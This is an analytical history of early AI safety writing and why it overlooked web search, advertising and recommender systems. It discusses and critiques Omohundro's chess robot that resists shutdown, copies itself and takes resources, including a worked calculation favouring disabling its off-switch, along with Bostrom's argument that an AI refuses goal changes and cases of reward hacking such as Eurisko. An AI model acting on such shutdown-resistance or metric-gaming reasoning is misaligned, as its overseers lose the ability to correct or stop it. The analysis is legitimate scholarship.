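Yudkowsky took even very small risks seriously. He thought the computer scientist Douglas Lenat had taken "a real (albeit tiny) risk" by switching on Eurisko, a program that learned rules of thumb from its own results, because nobody had yet ruled out that such a program could rapidly improve itself. He compared this to the fear, before the first atomic test, that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The Manhattan Project's physicists allegedly put that chance at three in a million. With six billion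 people alive in 2001, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 18,000 expected deaths, so someone who reasoned this way could sensibly worry about an obscure research program before a search engine.

Yudkowsky did notice one piece of live search software, an advanced program called Webmind. After a company announced in April 2001 that it might shut the program down, he asked on a mailing list whether anyone had tried "explaining to the current Webmind instantiation that it's about to die", according to McCullagh's *Wired* article *Making HAL Your Pal* (2001). He was interested in whether the program might be a mind, and its effects on the people who searched with it do not seem to have come up.

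### The paperclip machine

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) also explicitly limited its scope, describing the ethics of superintelligence in its abstract as "quite distinct from any ethical problems arising in current automation and information systems". Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. This excluded the chess computer Deep Blue, as well as corporations, which he considered too loosely integrated to count as intellects. He said superintelligence in a single domain was worth exploring, and a program that predicted what millions of people would click might have been a candidate, but his paper was about general superintelligence.

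Bostrom uses the paperclip example twice in the paper. He first uses it to show that a very intelligent machine need not have humanlike motives, since a brilliant planner could, without contradiction, have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible. He then uses it to show how such a machine might come about without malice, if a well-meaning team made a big mistake in designing its goal system.

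Bostrom argued that nobody could correct the mistake afterwards, and he called the reason elementary. An agent whose top goal is X judges every option by how much X will result, including the option of letting someone change its goal to Y. It will normally expect less X after the change, so it will refuse. For the same reason, a machine that was friendly from the start would refuse to become unfriendly. This is why Bostrom put so much weight on the initial choice of goal.

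Yudkowsky had already discussed a similar scenario in 2001, in which someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and it turns the Solar System into computers to work on the problem. He attributed this kind of story to sceptics. He answered that everyone who hears it knows at once that the outcome is unfriendly, so the task is to build an AI that fully understands how people make that judgement.

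Two of Bostrom's other worries are closer to web systems than his paperclip example is. One was that the makers of a superintelligence might have it serve only themselves or whoever commissioned it. The other was a "false utopia", a world that people would now consider desirable but that had irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing. A feed that serves its owner resembles the first on a small scale, and a feed that gives people exactly what they click on resembles the second. But people can close or regulate a feed, and Bostrom was concerned with outcomes that nobody could undo. He compared superintelligence with other threats to the species, such as nanotechnology weapons, and concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care.

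### Omohundro's chess robot

Bostrom's scenario requires somebody to choose a bad goal. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives*, posted in late 2007 and published the next year, that an AI with a harmless goal could also be dangerous. He presented the argument in March 2008 at a conference on artificial general intelligence in Memphis, using the example of a chess-playing robot. According to the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he said that unless its designers were very careful, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, behaving like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

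The argument starts from the expected utility theorem in economics. As Omohundro stated it, any agent must act as if it were maximizing expected utility, or else others can exploit it. His example was someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person would keep paying to travel in a circle without ever ending up better off by their own standards. People and animals fix such flaws only after a competitor has exploited them. A self-improving AI could look for and remove its flaws in advance, so it would come closer to being a utility maximizer over time.

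Almost any goal then leads to several "drives". The AI will try to improve itself, because better algorithms will help it for the rest of its existence. It will protect its utility function, with some odd exceptions, such as an agent that gives itself a desire for revenge to deter attackers. It will protect itself and acquire space, time, energy and matter. It will treat any barriers its designers put up as problems to solve.

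Take self-protection. Suppose that the chess robot expects to win 1,000 games a year for the next ten years, and that it sees a 20 percent chance of its owner switching it off for good tomorrow. It can leave the switch alone or spend a day disabling it:

leave the switch alone: 0.8 × 10,000 = 8,000 games

disable the switch: about 9,997 games

The higher number comes from the robot having a goal that covers the future and being able to plan and reach the switch, not from a programmed fear of death.

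An ad ranker of the time had none of these. It optimized only for the next click, which a shutdown tomorrow would not affect. The argument would begin to apply if engineers set a recommender to maximize clicks over ten years and let it plan freely.

The theorem supports less of the argument than Omohundro's presentation might suggest. It shows that inconsistent preferences put an agent at a disadvantage, but it does not determine what the agent prefers. An agent that wanted above all to be switched off at midnight would still be consistent. A click predictor with inconsistent preferences would keep them until an engineer noticed and fixed them.

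*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) raises a different objection. A chess program searches only legal moves, and its goal is defined only for those moves, so more computing power will not lead it to consider breaking into another computer. This seems right about ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro was writing about systems that act in the world, so his robot has a much wider range of options by assumption. The objection also applies to ad rankers, and is a good reason not to expect one to resist shutdown. It is less reassuring about other harms, because a ranker can change what people read and want just by choosing from its ordinary list.

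Omohundro came closer to the problems of web systems when he discussed how an AI measures its own success. If a chess robot's goal is to maximize its count of games won, it can stop playing and increase the count directly. The count is a proxy objective. Omohundro's remedy was to define the goal in terms of what you want to happen in the world. That is feasible for chess, where the rules define a win, but it was much harder for a search engine, because its logs didn't record whether a click had helped the user.

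In the paper, Omohundro gave several examples of people corrupting measures. Pupils cheat on tests, and some teachers whose pay depended on test scores helped them. Authors have a reason to write glowing reviews of their own books on Amazon. He also mentioned the fight over placement in Google's search results, so at least one of the best-known early papers on AI safety did refer to web ranking as a measure that people corrupt. But the Google example is about people cheating the software, and none of the examples covers the possibility that the software might exploit its users.

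Elsewhere in the paper, Omohundro described companies engaging in that kind of exploitation. He wrote that markets reward businesses for creating situations in which people act irrationally, and he listed gambling and addiction to television and video games among the results. Critics later described social media in similar terms. Omohundro used the passage to explain why an AI would want to get rid of its own irrationalities before anyone exploited them.

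Omohundro also knew of a real learning program that had gone wrong by maximizing a proxy. This was Eurisko, which Yudkowsky had used to illustrate the chance of a runaway mind. Eurisko rated its rules by how often they contributed to good results. One rule earned an excellent rating just by finding highly rated rules and adding itself to the list of rules that had proposed them.

### Tanks and smiley faces

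Yudkowsky's August 2006 draft chapter appeared in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited for Oxford University Press. Yudkowsky (2008) distinguished two ways of failing to build a Friendly AI. A philosophical failure is choosing the wrong thing to build, such as an AI that imposes a favourite political system. A technical failure is writing code that does not do what its programmers think it does, even though the computer executes it exactly as written.

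Yudkowsky illustrated technical failure with a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then correctly classified all 100 photographs they had held back from the same set, but when the Pentagon tested it, it did no better than chance. The tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. Yudkowsky noted that the story might be apocryphal, but said failures of this type were a major practical concern for people who built neural networks.

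Yudkowsky's other example came from Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train simple machines to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and then to build the result into more powerful machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky asked whether the trained network would put a tiny smiley face in the same category as a smiling human. If so, a superintelligence with these values might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* points out that he meant the question seriously and went on to answer yes.

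Testing would not reveal the problem, for the same reason as in the tank story. While the AI is weak, it can produce smiles only by doing what its makers want, so the measure and the aim match in every test. They stop matching once the AI is powerful enough to manufacture smiley faces itself.

This is a good account of proxy failure in a learned system. With few changes, it would describe the systems that Google, Microsoft and YouTube were running.

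| System | What people wanted | What it learned or maximized | When the two came apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank classifier | Finding tanks | Cloudy skies | The weather no longer matched |
| AI trained on smiles | Human happiness | Images that count as smiles | The AI could make such images |
| Chess robot with a counter | Winning games | The number in the counter | The robot could edit its memory |
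| YouTube before 2012 | Videos that people enjoy | Clicks | Video makers wrote misleading titles |

YouTube only partly matches Yudkowsky's smiley-face example, in which the circumstances change because the AI becomes more powerful. YouTube's circumstances changed because people responded to its software, which did not need to become any smarter. Someone working only from Yudkowsky's example might therefore have expected a weak system to be safe.

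Netflix used a test much like the one the tank classifier had passed. Its contest, which opened about a month after the date on Yudkowsky's draft, judged entries only on how well they predicted old ratings. A program could predict those very well and still do badly once it started choosing films for people, just as the network could pass on the second set of photographs and still fail in use.

Yudkowsky instead used examples involving an AI with its own nanotechnology. His chapter was for a book about global catastrophes, so it's understandable that he left out misleading ads. But a missing concept can't explain why he didn't make the connection, since he understood the mechanism and knew that it caused trouble in ordinary neural networks.

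### Hibbard's two objections

Yudkowsky had asked for comments on his draft. Hibbard (2006) responded in *Reply to AIRisk*, where he objected angrily to the smiley-face example. He wrote that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one particular kind of neural network. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns to choose those that bring more reward. Hibbard regarded it as a general framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, a separation he noted Yudkowsky also made. He added that even simple networks could learn to tell a smiley face from a human face, and that it was contradictory to imagine an AI clever enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to tell the difference.

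The last point is the weakest because, as Yudkowsky notes in his chapter, an AI does not read its code and hand it back if the programmers made a mistake. A superintelligence could understand that its makers had wanted real happiness and still pursue whatever its trained network rewarded. Hibbard's claim that a network can learn finer distinctions with more training is stronger. By 2004 he had also revised his proposal so that people's expressions of agreement would train the AI to recognize happiness, and recognized happiness would then train its actions. This would let people correct the AI's measure of happiness, at least while they can still see that it is going wrong.

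The other objection was political. Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), sent to two mailing lists on 9 May, argued that the Institute had ignored who would own advanced AI. Individual researchers might have the key ideas, but the most powerful systems would run on computers costing $5 billion, not $5,000, and so would belong to wealthy organizations. These organizations would give the AIs their own values, which for a corporation meant profit. The dangerous systems would be those "capable of developing close personal relations with huge numbers of people". Hibbard wanted a government agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules, as governments already did for cars, household chemicals and pollution.

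Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered within a day. He thought the critique rested on a different model of AI, in which AIs were powerful tools, many groups made progress at about the same rate, and officials could inspect a design and tell whether it was safe. He rejected all of this. He was frightened of people who would destroy the world by accident because they did not understand what they were building. In his view, people who fought over which values to give an AI were only fighting over who got to commit suicide. He wrote that he was not worried about programs "with major social effects, owned by powerful organizations" that could not rapidly improve themselves, and that he might dismiss the matter as "ordinary politics".

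Someone had raised the subject of large, profit-driven, socially powerful AI with the Institute's main researcher, who considered it and declined to take it up. This is probably the clearest evidence from the period about why web systems stayed out of the safety literature. He declined because he expected AI to arrive through rapid self-improvement. If he was right, the social effects of weaker programs would soon be unimportant by comparison.

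Hibbard's description fits later social media feeds better than anything Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Omohundro wrote in these years, since the feeds learned from behaviour, belonged to corporations, served their profits and reached huge numbers of people. He deserves less credit for forecasting those feeds in particular, because he was writing about machines far beyond human ability, he did not mention search or advertising, and "close personal relations" sounds more like a chatbot than a news feed.

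### Did these writers assume symbolic AI?

People who say early safety writers assumed AI would be symbolic are confusing how those writers thought an AI would think with how they thought it would store its goals.

The claim is mostly wrong about how these writers expected AI to think. Yudkowsky had dismissed classical AI in 2001, and when he and Hibbard disagreed about learning in 2003, neither defended hand-written rules. Hibbard had written that Bayesian reasoning, the updating of probabilities in the light of evidence, was not enough for intelligence, and that learning from experience and reinforcement was fundamental. Yudkowsky replied that reinforcement learning itself emerges from Bayesian reasoning, and he compared non-Bayesian reasoning to a perpetual motion machine. Omohundro told his audience that he did not care whether a system consisted of neural nets, theorem provers or genetic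 algorithms, because the same pressures applied to all of them. Bostrom allowed for superintelligence in networked computers or even in cultured brain tissue.

A preference for Bayesian methods would not have kept anyone away from web systems either. The click predictor that Microsoft put into Bing in 2009 was Bayesian, and its designers used the word in the title of their paper.

Early AI safety writers mostly had in mind an AI with explicitly stated goals. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to store its goals as explicit statements because it could not otherwise understand or improve them. He thought programmers could later turn such goals into independent drives if they needed to, but that the reverse would be much harder. Bostrom recommended "a definite, declarative goal-structure with a clearly identified top goal", since his argument about the stability of goals applied to a machine built that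 way. Omohundro predicted explicit goals rather than recommending them. He accepted that the first systems might have goals buried in an algorithm, but he expected a self-improving system to work out what its goals were and write them down, so that it could protect them while it changed itself.

Much of the Friendly AI literature was about how to word a statement of an AI's goal and keep it intact, but a click predictor contains no such statement. Yudkowsky wrote more directly about statistical learning in 2012 and 2013, when others suggested Google Maps to him as a model of safe AI.

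Hibbard is a partial exception. The AI he proposed would have learned its values from people's reactions, which is closer to how web systems worked. Yudkowsky used the proposal in his chapter as an example of what not to do.

### "Call me when you have running code"

Most computer scientists who heard about Friendly AI in 2001 did not think it worth discussing, judging by the few who commented. McCullagh asked researchers in the field several questions when Yudkowsky released a preliminary version of *Creating Friendly AI* that April. One well-known researcher, who remained anonymous, called it worthless speculation and asked to be contacted again when there was running code. Yudkowsky told *Wired* that the Institute had no code yet but had something close to it, which any fairly advanced AI project could easily implement.

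Alon Halevy, then at the University of Washington and an editor of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, was the researcher who did give his name. He said that "as a practical matter" he was not concerned at all about whether AI was friendly. He thought building a reasonably intelligent system was so hard that making it friendly would be relatively easy by comparison. He was right about how hard it was to build such a system in 2001, but the difficulty of building a system is no guide to how hard it will be to make safe.

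Some of Yudkowsky's circle agreed with the anonymous researcher. On a mailing list for transhumanists, who hope to enhance human abilities through technology, Eugene Leitl supported the demand for running code and wrote that nothing convinces better than a good demonstration. Tymes (2001) agreed in a reply on the same list and mentioned having once offered to help implement part of Yudkowsky's plans.

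Both sides were talking about a machine with general intelligence, which did not exist. Google's code was already handling 70 million searches a day, but nobody in the article asked whether that code was friendly. Halevy later joined Google and co-wrote *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*.

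## What the conference records show, 2005–2012

Between 2005 and 2012, people who worried about advanced AI and people who built web systems sometimes spoke at the same conferences. The programmes and reports from those conferences contain almost nothing about search, advertising or recommendation as a safety problem. The clearest exception is an answer that Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, gave at the Singularity Institute's 2007 conference.

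### Machine ethics in 2005

In autumn 2005, Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen chaired a symposium on machine ethics for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). It brought together computer scientists and philosophers, according to *The status of machine ethics* (2007). Older work on computer ethics was mostly about how people misuse machines, while machine ethics was about how machines behave towards people and each other. Machine ethics would therefore cover a program that ranks misleading pages highly.

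The speakers mostly chose other examples. The contents list from AAAI (2005) includes papers on Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the moral status of autonomous robots and a utilitarian robot called Utilibot. The Andersons and Armen had built an adviser for medical dilemmas. In its main example, a patient refuses an operation that the doctor believes would save the patient's life, and the doctor must decide whether to accept the refusal or ask more questions. Such a case has one decision and one person to protect, whereas an ad ranker makes billions of decisions, hardly any of which would look like a dilemma on its own.

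Bill Hibbard, who had argued with Yudkowsky about corporate AI two years earlier, thought the symposium had left out the most important methods. In *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, he complained that every paper on implementation relied on logic, except one by Marcello Guarini, who had trained a neural network, and that none considered reinforcement learning. Hibbard had a grievance, since the organizers had rejected his paper and offered him a poster instead. But if his description is right, the claim that early safety researchers studied symbolic AI is much truer of machine ethics than of the Friendly AI writers.

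Hibbard's *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005) argued that intelligent machines would end the roughly equal distribution of intelligence among people, and called for a political movement to regulate the machines' motives. This paper would probably not have brought web systems into the discussion either.

### 148 summit recordings

The Singularity Institute, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit at Stanford in 2006. The "singularity" is a hypothetical time when machines become more intelligent than people and the future becomes very hard to predict. Each year about 25 speakers spoke over two days, usually to more than 800 people, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*.

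MIRI's page lists 148 recordings from the seven summits, including panels and opening remarks. None has a title that names web search, online advertising, recommendation, or a product that provides one of them. The table gives the closest title for each year, so readers can apply a looser rule.

| Year | Recordings | Title closest to web systems |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 15 | None close |
| 2007 | 25 | Norvig, "The history and future of technological change" |
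| 2008 | 15 | Nova Spivack, "Collective intelligence and the emerging global brain" |
| 2009 | 31 | Michael Nielsen, "Collaborative networks in scientific discovery" |
| 2010 | 21 | None close |
| 2011 | 24 | Riley Crane, "Rethinking communication" |
| 2012 | 17 | Norvig, "Channeling the Flood of Data" |

MIRI's list of Singularity Summit talks may be incomplete. It omits a debate on emulating biological systems that appears in *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, which stops at 2011. Neither list has a title on search, ads or recommendation.

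The absence of talks on web search is less striking given the rest of the programme. Only about ten of the 148 titles are plainly about AI safety or the dangers of AI. Most of the others are about subjects such as ageing, brains, genomics and economic growth, so the summits are a poor sample of what safety researchers discussed among themselves. But the organizers found room for talks on quantum computing, regenerating mice and unemployment caused by robots, so a lack of space can't be why nobody spoke about web search.

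Titles are also weak evidence about what people said. Norvig's 2007 talk scores zero under this rule, but in it he discussed Google's search engine, and afterwards he described one of the engine's feedback loops. The programme lists only what the organizers chose to advertise, so it leaves out speakers' answers to questions and conversations over lunch.

### What Norvig said in 2007

Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, was unusually well placed to connect the two subjects. He joined Google in 2001 as director of search quality and became director of research four years later, according to MIT Technology Review's *Q&A* (2007).

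At the 2005 Accelerating Change conference, Peter Norvig spoke of "AI in the Middle". According to notes quoted in *Accelerating Change, AI, and Peter Norvig* (2005), he meant that authors write trillions of words, software detects patterns in them, and intelligent readers sort through the results. In this picture, the software simply connects the people at both ends.

In his September 2007 summit talk, Norvig mainly argued against expecting sudden change. Bailey's *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (2007) reports that he accepted that some forecasts had been far too cautious. In a 1986 novel set 1,500 years in the future, Arthur C. Clarke had imagined an archive of a few billion pages that one person at a time could search, with answers in tens of seconds. Twenty years later, Google stored tens of billions of pages and answered tens of thousands of people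 in tenths of a second. But world economic output had grown at a fairly steady 1.6 percent a year for a century, with no sign of speeding up. *Google and Continuous Improvement* (2007), an audience member's account, reports that Norvig had also searched for AI papers containing "unlike previous" and found that researchers had been announcing breakthroughs at much the same rate since 1968.

He then listed what general AI would need: a logic that can handle uncertainty, a way to represent the world at several levels of detail, learning that works on both, a lot of data, continuous updating, and efficiency. Click predictors at Google and Microsoft already met the last three requirements or soon would.

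The roboticist Rodney Brooks asked Norvig whether any behaviour had emerged from Google's huge systems that surprised him. "We were all surprised at how game theoretic it is," Norvig answered (Farber 2007, *Google co-evolving with the Web*). He explained that Google had copied and indexed the web and thought of the index as a reflection of it. Google "hadn't expected" that website owners would respond whenever it changed something, and that it would then respond to them.

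Norvig, a senior Google researcher, was describing a feedback loop in a live system at a safety organization's conference. The loop also undermines the picture of AI in the middle, because the authors at one end were now writing for the software. But it ran through website owners, and Norvig did not say that ranking might change what searchers want or believe. His surprise is a little odd, since Brin and Page had already described in 1998 how companies manipulated search engines, though he may have been surprised by the scale.

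Nobody seems to have pursued the point. Bailey covered Norvig's talk but left out the exchange with Brooks. Omohundro spoke at the same summit and mentioned the fight over placement in Google's results in the paper he posted later that year. He may well have thought of the example independently, since manipulation of search results was common knowledge by then.

Other speakers talked about things that already existed. J. Storrs Hall repeated the economist Robin Hanson's remark that people already live with superhuman psychopaths, namely corporations, and survive. Hall credited this partly to transparency, since outsiders audit a company's books, and he wanted AI source code to be open for the same reason. James Hughes, who ran an institute on the ethics of emerging technologies, pointed to the Storm worm, malware that had infected more than 50 million computers and attacked anyone who tried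 to stop it. He speculated that minds with a will of their own might evolve from primitive AIs already on the Internet. As with Yudkowsky and Webmind in 2001, the interest was in whether such software might become a mind.

The speakers also disagreed about how soon human-level AI would arrive. In 2007, Peter Voss, who ran an AI company, thought it would quite likely arrive within five years. Someone who believed that had little reason to spend those years studying ad ranking.

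Barney Pell also came from the search business. He ran Powerset, a search engine start-up, but his summit talk was about how to design and fund general AI. Pell, Norvig, Omohundro, Brooks and Voss later gave interviews to *The Futurist*. According to The Kurzweil Library's *The AI Chasers* (2008), the questions covered how AI would develop, when it might reach human level, and how worried people should be about killer robots.

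### General AI as the meeting point

When people at Google met researchers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), they usually discussed AGI. In May 2007, Ben Goertzel, who ran a small company called Novamente and spoke at most of the summits, gave a talk at Google about building AGI. Norvig introduced him with a joke, which Goertzel paraphrased from memory in *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?* (2007). In his version, Larry Page had asked whether Google should be doing something about strong AI, so Norvig put "Human-level intelligence" into the project schedule for 2030. Within an hour, somebody had added a Macintosh version, due 90 days later.

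Goertzel came away convinced that Google was not seriously trying to build AGI. He described its approach as coding plus masses of data, including "data regarding clicks on ads". He thought this would produce useful narrow tools but never a general mind. He knew what Google's systems learned from, but considered them irrelevant to the problem he cared about. He also said he could discuss Google's slogan, "Don't Be Evil", at length as a philosophy of Friendly AI, but chose not to.

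The AGI researchers' own annual conference grew out of a 2006 workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, and first met in 2008, when Omohundro presented his chess robot. MIRI's *Index of Transcripts* (2013) lists two talks that Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute gave at the 2011 conference, presumably the one described as Google's in Karnofsky's notes. One proposed whole brain emulation, copying a human brain into software, as a route to safe AGI. The other was about giving an AI risk-averse preferences. Such an AI might prefer a modest but certain reward to an attempt at taking over the world.

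### Where web researchers met

The engineers had their own conferences. Brin and Page presented Google at the World Wide Web conference (WWW) in 1998, and the Microsoft paper on predicting clicks and the Yahoo paper on news appeared there later. McMahan and colleagues presented Google's click predictor at KDD, the main conference on data mining. RecSys, a conference on recommender systems, began in 2007, during the Netflix Prize.

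Norvig's co-evolution was a research topic in its own right at AIRWeb, a series of workshops on "adversarial information retrieval" that began in 2005. Its main subject was web spam, meaning pages that people make in order to fool a search engine. PageRank's formula shows why spam paid. A page that nobody links to still gets the minimum score of 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. If its only link goes to a spammer's shop, it passes on

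0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275.

A thousand such pages therefore add about 127 to the shop's score, while the average page on the web scores about 1. The search engine then has to find and discount the fake links, the spammers disguise them better, and the cycle repeats.

Web spam researchers were studying Goodhart's law in a working system. Like Omohundro, they treated the search engine as the victim and the people gaming it as attackers.

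Some people did discuss search engines as an ethical problem. Santa Clara University's *The Ethics and Politics of Search Engines*, an evening event apparently held in the mid-2000s, examined the patterns that search engines create in information, "including who understands them and who owns them". The university had held a similar event on video games and planned another on databases. The organizers saw search as an information tool with social consequences, so a safety researcher looking for events about AI could easily have missed it.

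Summit titles aren't enough to determine which group paid less attention to the other. A fair comparison would also require counting the talks on harm to users at KDD, WWW, AIRWeb and RecSys.

### The AAAI panel, 2008–2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of AAAI, commissioned a study of AI's long-term effects on society. He and Bart Selman of Cornell co-chaired a panel of 25 researchers, including themselves. After several months of emails and phone calls, 19 of them met at Asilomar in California on 21 and 22 February 2009. Biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering. The chairs liked the association but stressed that the biologists had faced a sudden breakthrough, while AI researchers were openly a little disappointed with their field's progress.

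AAAI asked the panel to respond to concerns about loss of human control, and named I. J. Good and the novelist Vernor Vinge as sources of those concerns. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Omohundro and Hibbard were not among the panel's 25 members. Sebastian Thrun, who worked on self-driving cars, is the only member on MIRI's list of summit speakers.

The panel divided into three groups. David McAllester chaired the group on the pace of progress and loss of control, Milind Tambe chaired the group on disruptive advances and their timing, and David Waltz chaired the group on ethics and law. At a public briefing in July 2009, IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) still described Tambe's group that way. A month later, Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, called the group's subject "shorter-term challenges" and gave no dates for disruptive advances.

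Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. McAllester's group suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. The panelists still agreed that it would be valuable to study how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, to reduce unexpected outcomes. Read broadly, that recommendation covers ad auctions as well as robots. Some panelists also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion".

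McAllester's group also complained that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists dwelt on radical long-term outcomes and overlooked the challenges of applications. AI researchers were thus making much the same criticism in 2009 that people now make of the early safety writers. The researchers' near-term list included privacy, better cooperation between people and machines, programs that can explain their reasoning, and criminal uses of AI. Waltz's group added liability for a machine's mistakes, medical and military decisions, and machines that simulate feelings.

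Neither list includes a system that optimizes clicks at its users' expense. Horvitz and Selman mentioned information retrieval, the field that includes search, among the areas where they expected AI to do great good. They mentioned personalized services only in connection with privacy. The panel had relevant expertise, since Horvitz worked for a company with its own search engine, David Parkes studied auctions, and Oren Etzioni had helped to build an early search engine. The published summary is short and may omit things the panel discussed. Still, if a panel that mostly doubted superintelligence and looked specifically for nearer problems also left this one out, belief in superintelligence can't fully explain the lag.

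The panel had some lasting influence. Microsoft's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* traces the long-running project of that name, which studies AI and society, back to the panel.

Tambe's group came closest to web systems when it discussed malware. Horvitz and Selman wrote that AI might one day carry out "deep and long-term learning and reasoning about individuals" and act on the results in secret. As far as they knew, no criminal or hostile government had done this yet. In March 2009, within weeks of the Asilomar meeting, Google began choosing ads based on the websites people had visited.

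## Who did notice problems with web systems, 2000–2015

From 2000 onwards, scholars and activists criticized search engines and personalized news, and engineers at Microsoft and Google published cases where their own metrics had misled them. Hardly any of these people wrote about AI safety. Some of the faults they described are examples of what alignment researchers later called *reward misspecification*, which means giving a system a measure of success that leaves out or misstates part of what its designers want.

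### Search engines and the "Daily Me"

*Shaping the web* (Introna and Nissenbaum, 2007), first published in 2000, argued that search engines systematically favoured some sites over others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. The Wilson Quarterly's *Searching Web Equality* summarizes the case. The web had roughly 800 million pages, and a 1999 study found that no leading search engine indexed more than 16 percent of them. All the engines combined covered only 42 percent. At Yahoo, where human editors chose most of the pages, a submitted page had about a one in four chance of being included. Introna and Nissenbaum feared that "popular, wealthy, and powerful sites" would overwhelm the rest. They wanted search engines to publish their ranking rules and develop more egalitarian ways of searching.

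This complaint is partly about misspecification, since counting links mismeasures what searchers want if the best page on a subject is obscure. But Introna and Nissenbaum also worried about fairness to the people who made the pages, and a search engine could be unfair to them while satisfying every searcher.

Ten years later, Laura Granka, a researcher at Google and Stanford, reviewed the debate in *The Politics of Search* (2010). She cited a dozen later works on the power of search engines, so the subject had its own literature by then. She noted that neither public oversight nor full disclosure had come about. She defended keeping ranking formulas secret, arguing that spammers would exploit a published formula and competitors would copy it, leaving users with several engines that returned the same sites.

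Granka also described how search engines had begun to learn from users. If people click the third result more often than the two above it, the engine may move it up. She compared this to a democratic system of "voting with your click". The comparison is generous, because people click before they have read the page. As a partial remedy, Granka mentioned measuring how long people then spent reading.

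In *Democracy and the Internet* (2001), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein worried about filters that worked perfectly. He discussed the "Daily Me", Nicholas Negroponte's name for a news package that each reader designs in advance. He argued that a democracy needs people to come across material they would not have chosen and to have some experiences in common. His main evidence was group polarization, a finding from more than a dozen countries. When people who lean the same way discuss an issue, they tend to end up with a more extreme version of that view, partly because they mostly hear arguments for their own side and partly because they want the others to think well of them.

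Most of Sunstein's examples were services on which users picked their own topics. The exception was TiVo, a television recorder that learned its owner's tastes and suggested programmes. Little of his essay is therefore about statistical AI, but his argument applies to it. The argument is a problem for anyone who hopes to fix recommender systems by measuring preferences better, because in his scenario the filter harms the public by giving each reader exactly what that reader asked for.

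Sunstein preferred voluntary remedies, such as political sites linking to their opponents, and was not sure that any response would be worthwhile. Others doubted his diagnosis. The sociologist Michael Schudson accepted that choosing one's own media was a mixed blessing, but argued in *Shaking Hands* that Sunstein's concern was exaggerated, because people also have shared experiences in everyday life and these did not seem to be declining.

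### Pariser and the "poor proxy"

In December 2009 Google began customizing search results for every user, based on what each was most likely to click. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), Eli Pariser, a political activist and board president of the advocacy group MoveOn, treated this as a sign of a general shift towards personalization. He applied Sunstein's argument about filters that people set up for themselves to filters that software learned without telling users.

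Pariser also came very close to the idea of a proxy objective. In The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), an interview from the week his book came out, he said that what people click on, such as sex and gossip, differs from what they need to know. He called what people will Like on Facebook a "poor proxy" for what they would like to see, and especially for what they need to see.

His other example in the interview was Netflix. He mistook root mean squared error, the accuracy score in the Netflix Prize, for an algorithm that measures the distance between films, but his main point holds. Suppose you would certainly give one film four stars and are equally likely to give another five stars or one. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error for the second film is its average, three stars, so a program that ranks by predicted rating always recommends the first. This serves people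 badly if they would accept a few bad films to find a great one.

Pariser's evidence did not fully support his argument. His best-known example, which he repeated in WNYC Studios' *The Filter Bubble*, was that two people he knew searched for "BP" during the 2010 oil spill, and one saw news about the spill while the other saw investment information. This shows that results could differ, but not how often they did or whether anyone's opinions narrowed as a result. The remedies he proposed did not depend on knowing either of these things. In a May 2011 newspaper article, excerpted in Who Built America?'s *The Filter Bubble*, he asked companies to make clear when they were personalizing and to let people adjust their own filters.

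### Ads that mention an arrest

Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, tested a live ad system from outside. Searches for her name had brought up ads from Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records, suggesting she had an arrest record, though she had none. Searches for three people called Jill brought up neutral ads from the same company, though its database listed arrest records under all three names.

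In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) tested whether this was a pattern. She took 63 first names, nearly all from two earlier studies that had used birth records to find names given mostly to black or mostly to white babies. She collected 2,184 full names of real people by searching for phrases such as "Ebony PhD" and by using a site that lists people who are active online. Where she could find a photograph, the first name matched the person's race 88 percent of the time for the black names and 96 percent for the white ones. In September and October 2012 she searched for each full name once on Google and once on the news site Reuters, which carried ads that Google supplied. She cleared the browser's history before each search so that earlier searches would not affect the ads.

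Instant Checkmate was the only one of the main advertisers to use the word "arrest". The table counts its ads.

| Site | Names | Instant Checkmate ads | Suggesting an arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Black-identifying | 488 | 291 (60%) |
| Reuters | White-identifying | 638 | 308 (48%) |
| Google | Black-identifying | 366 | 335 (92%) |
| Google | White-identifying | 66 | 53 (80%) |

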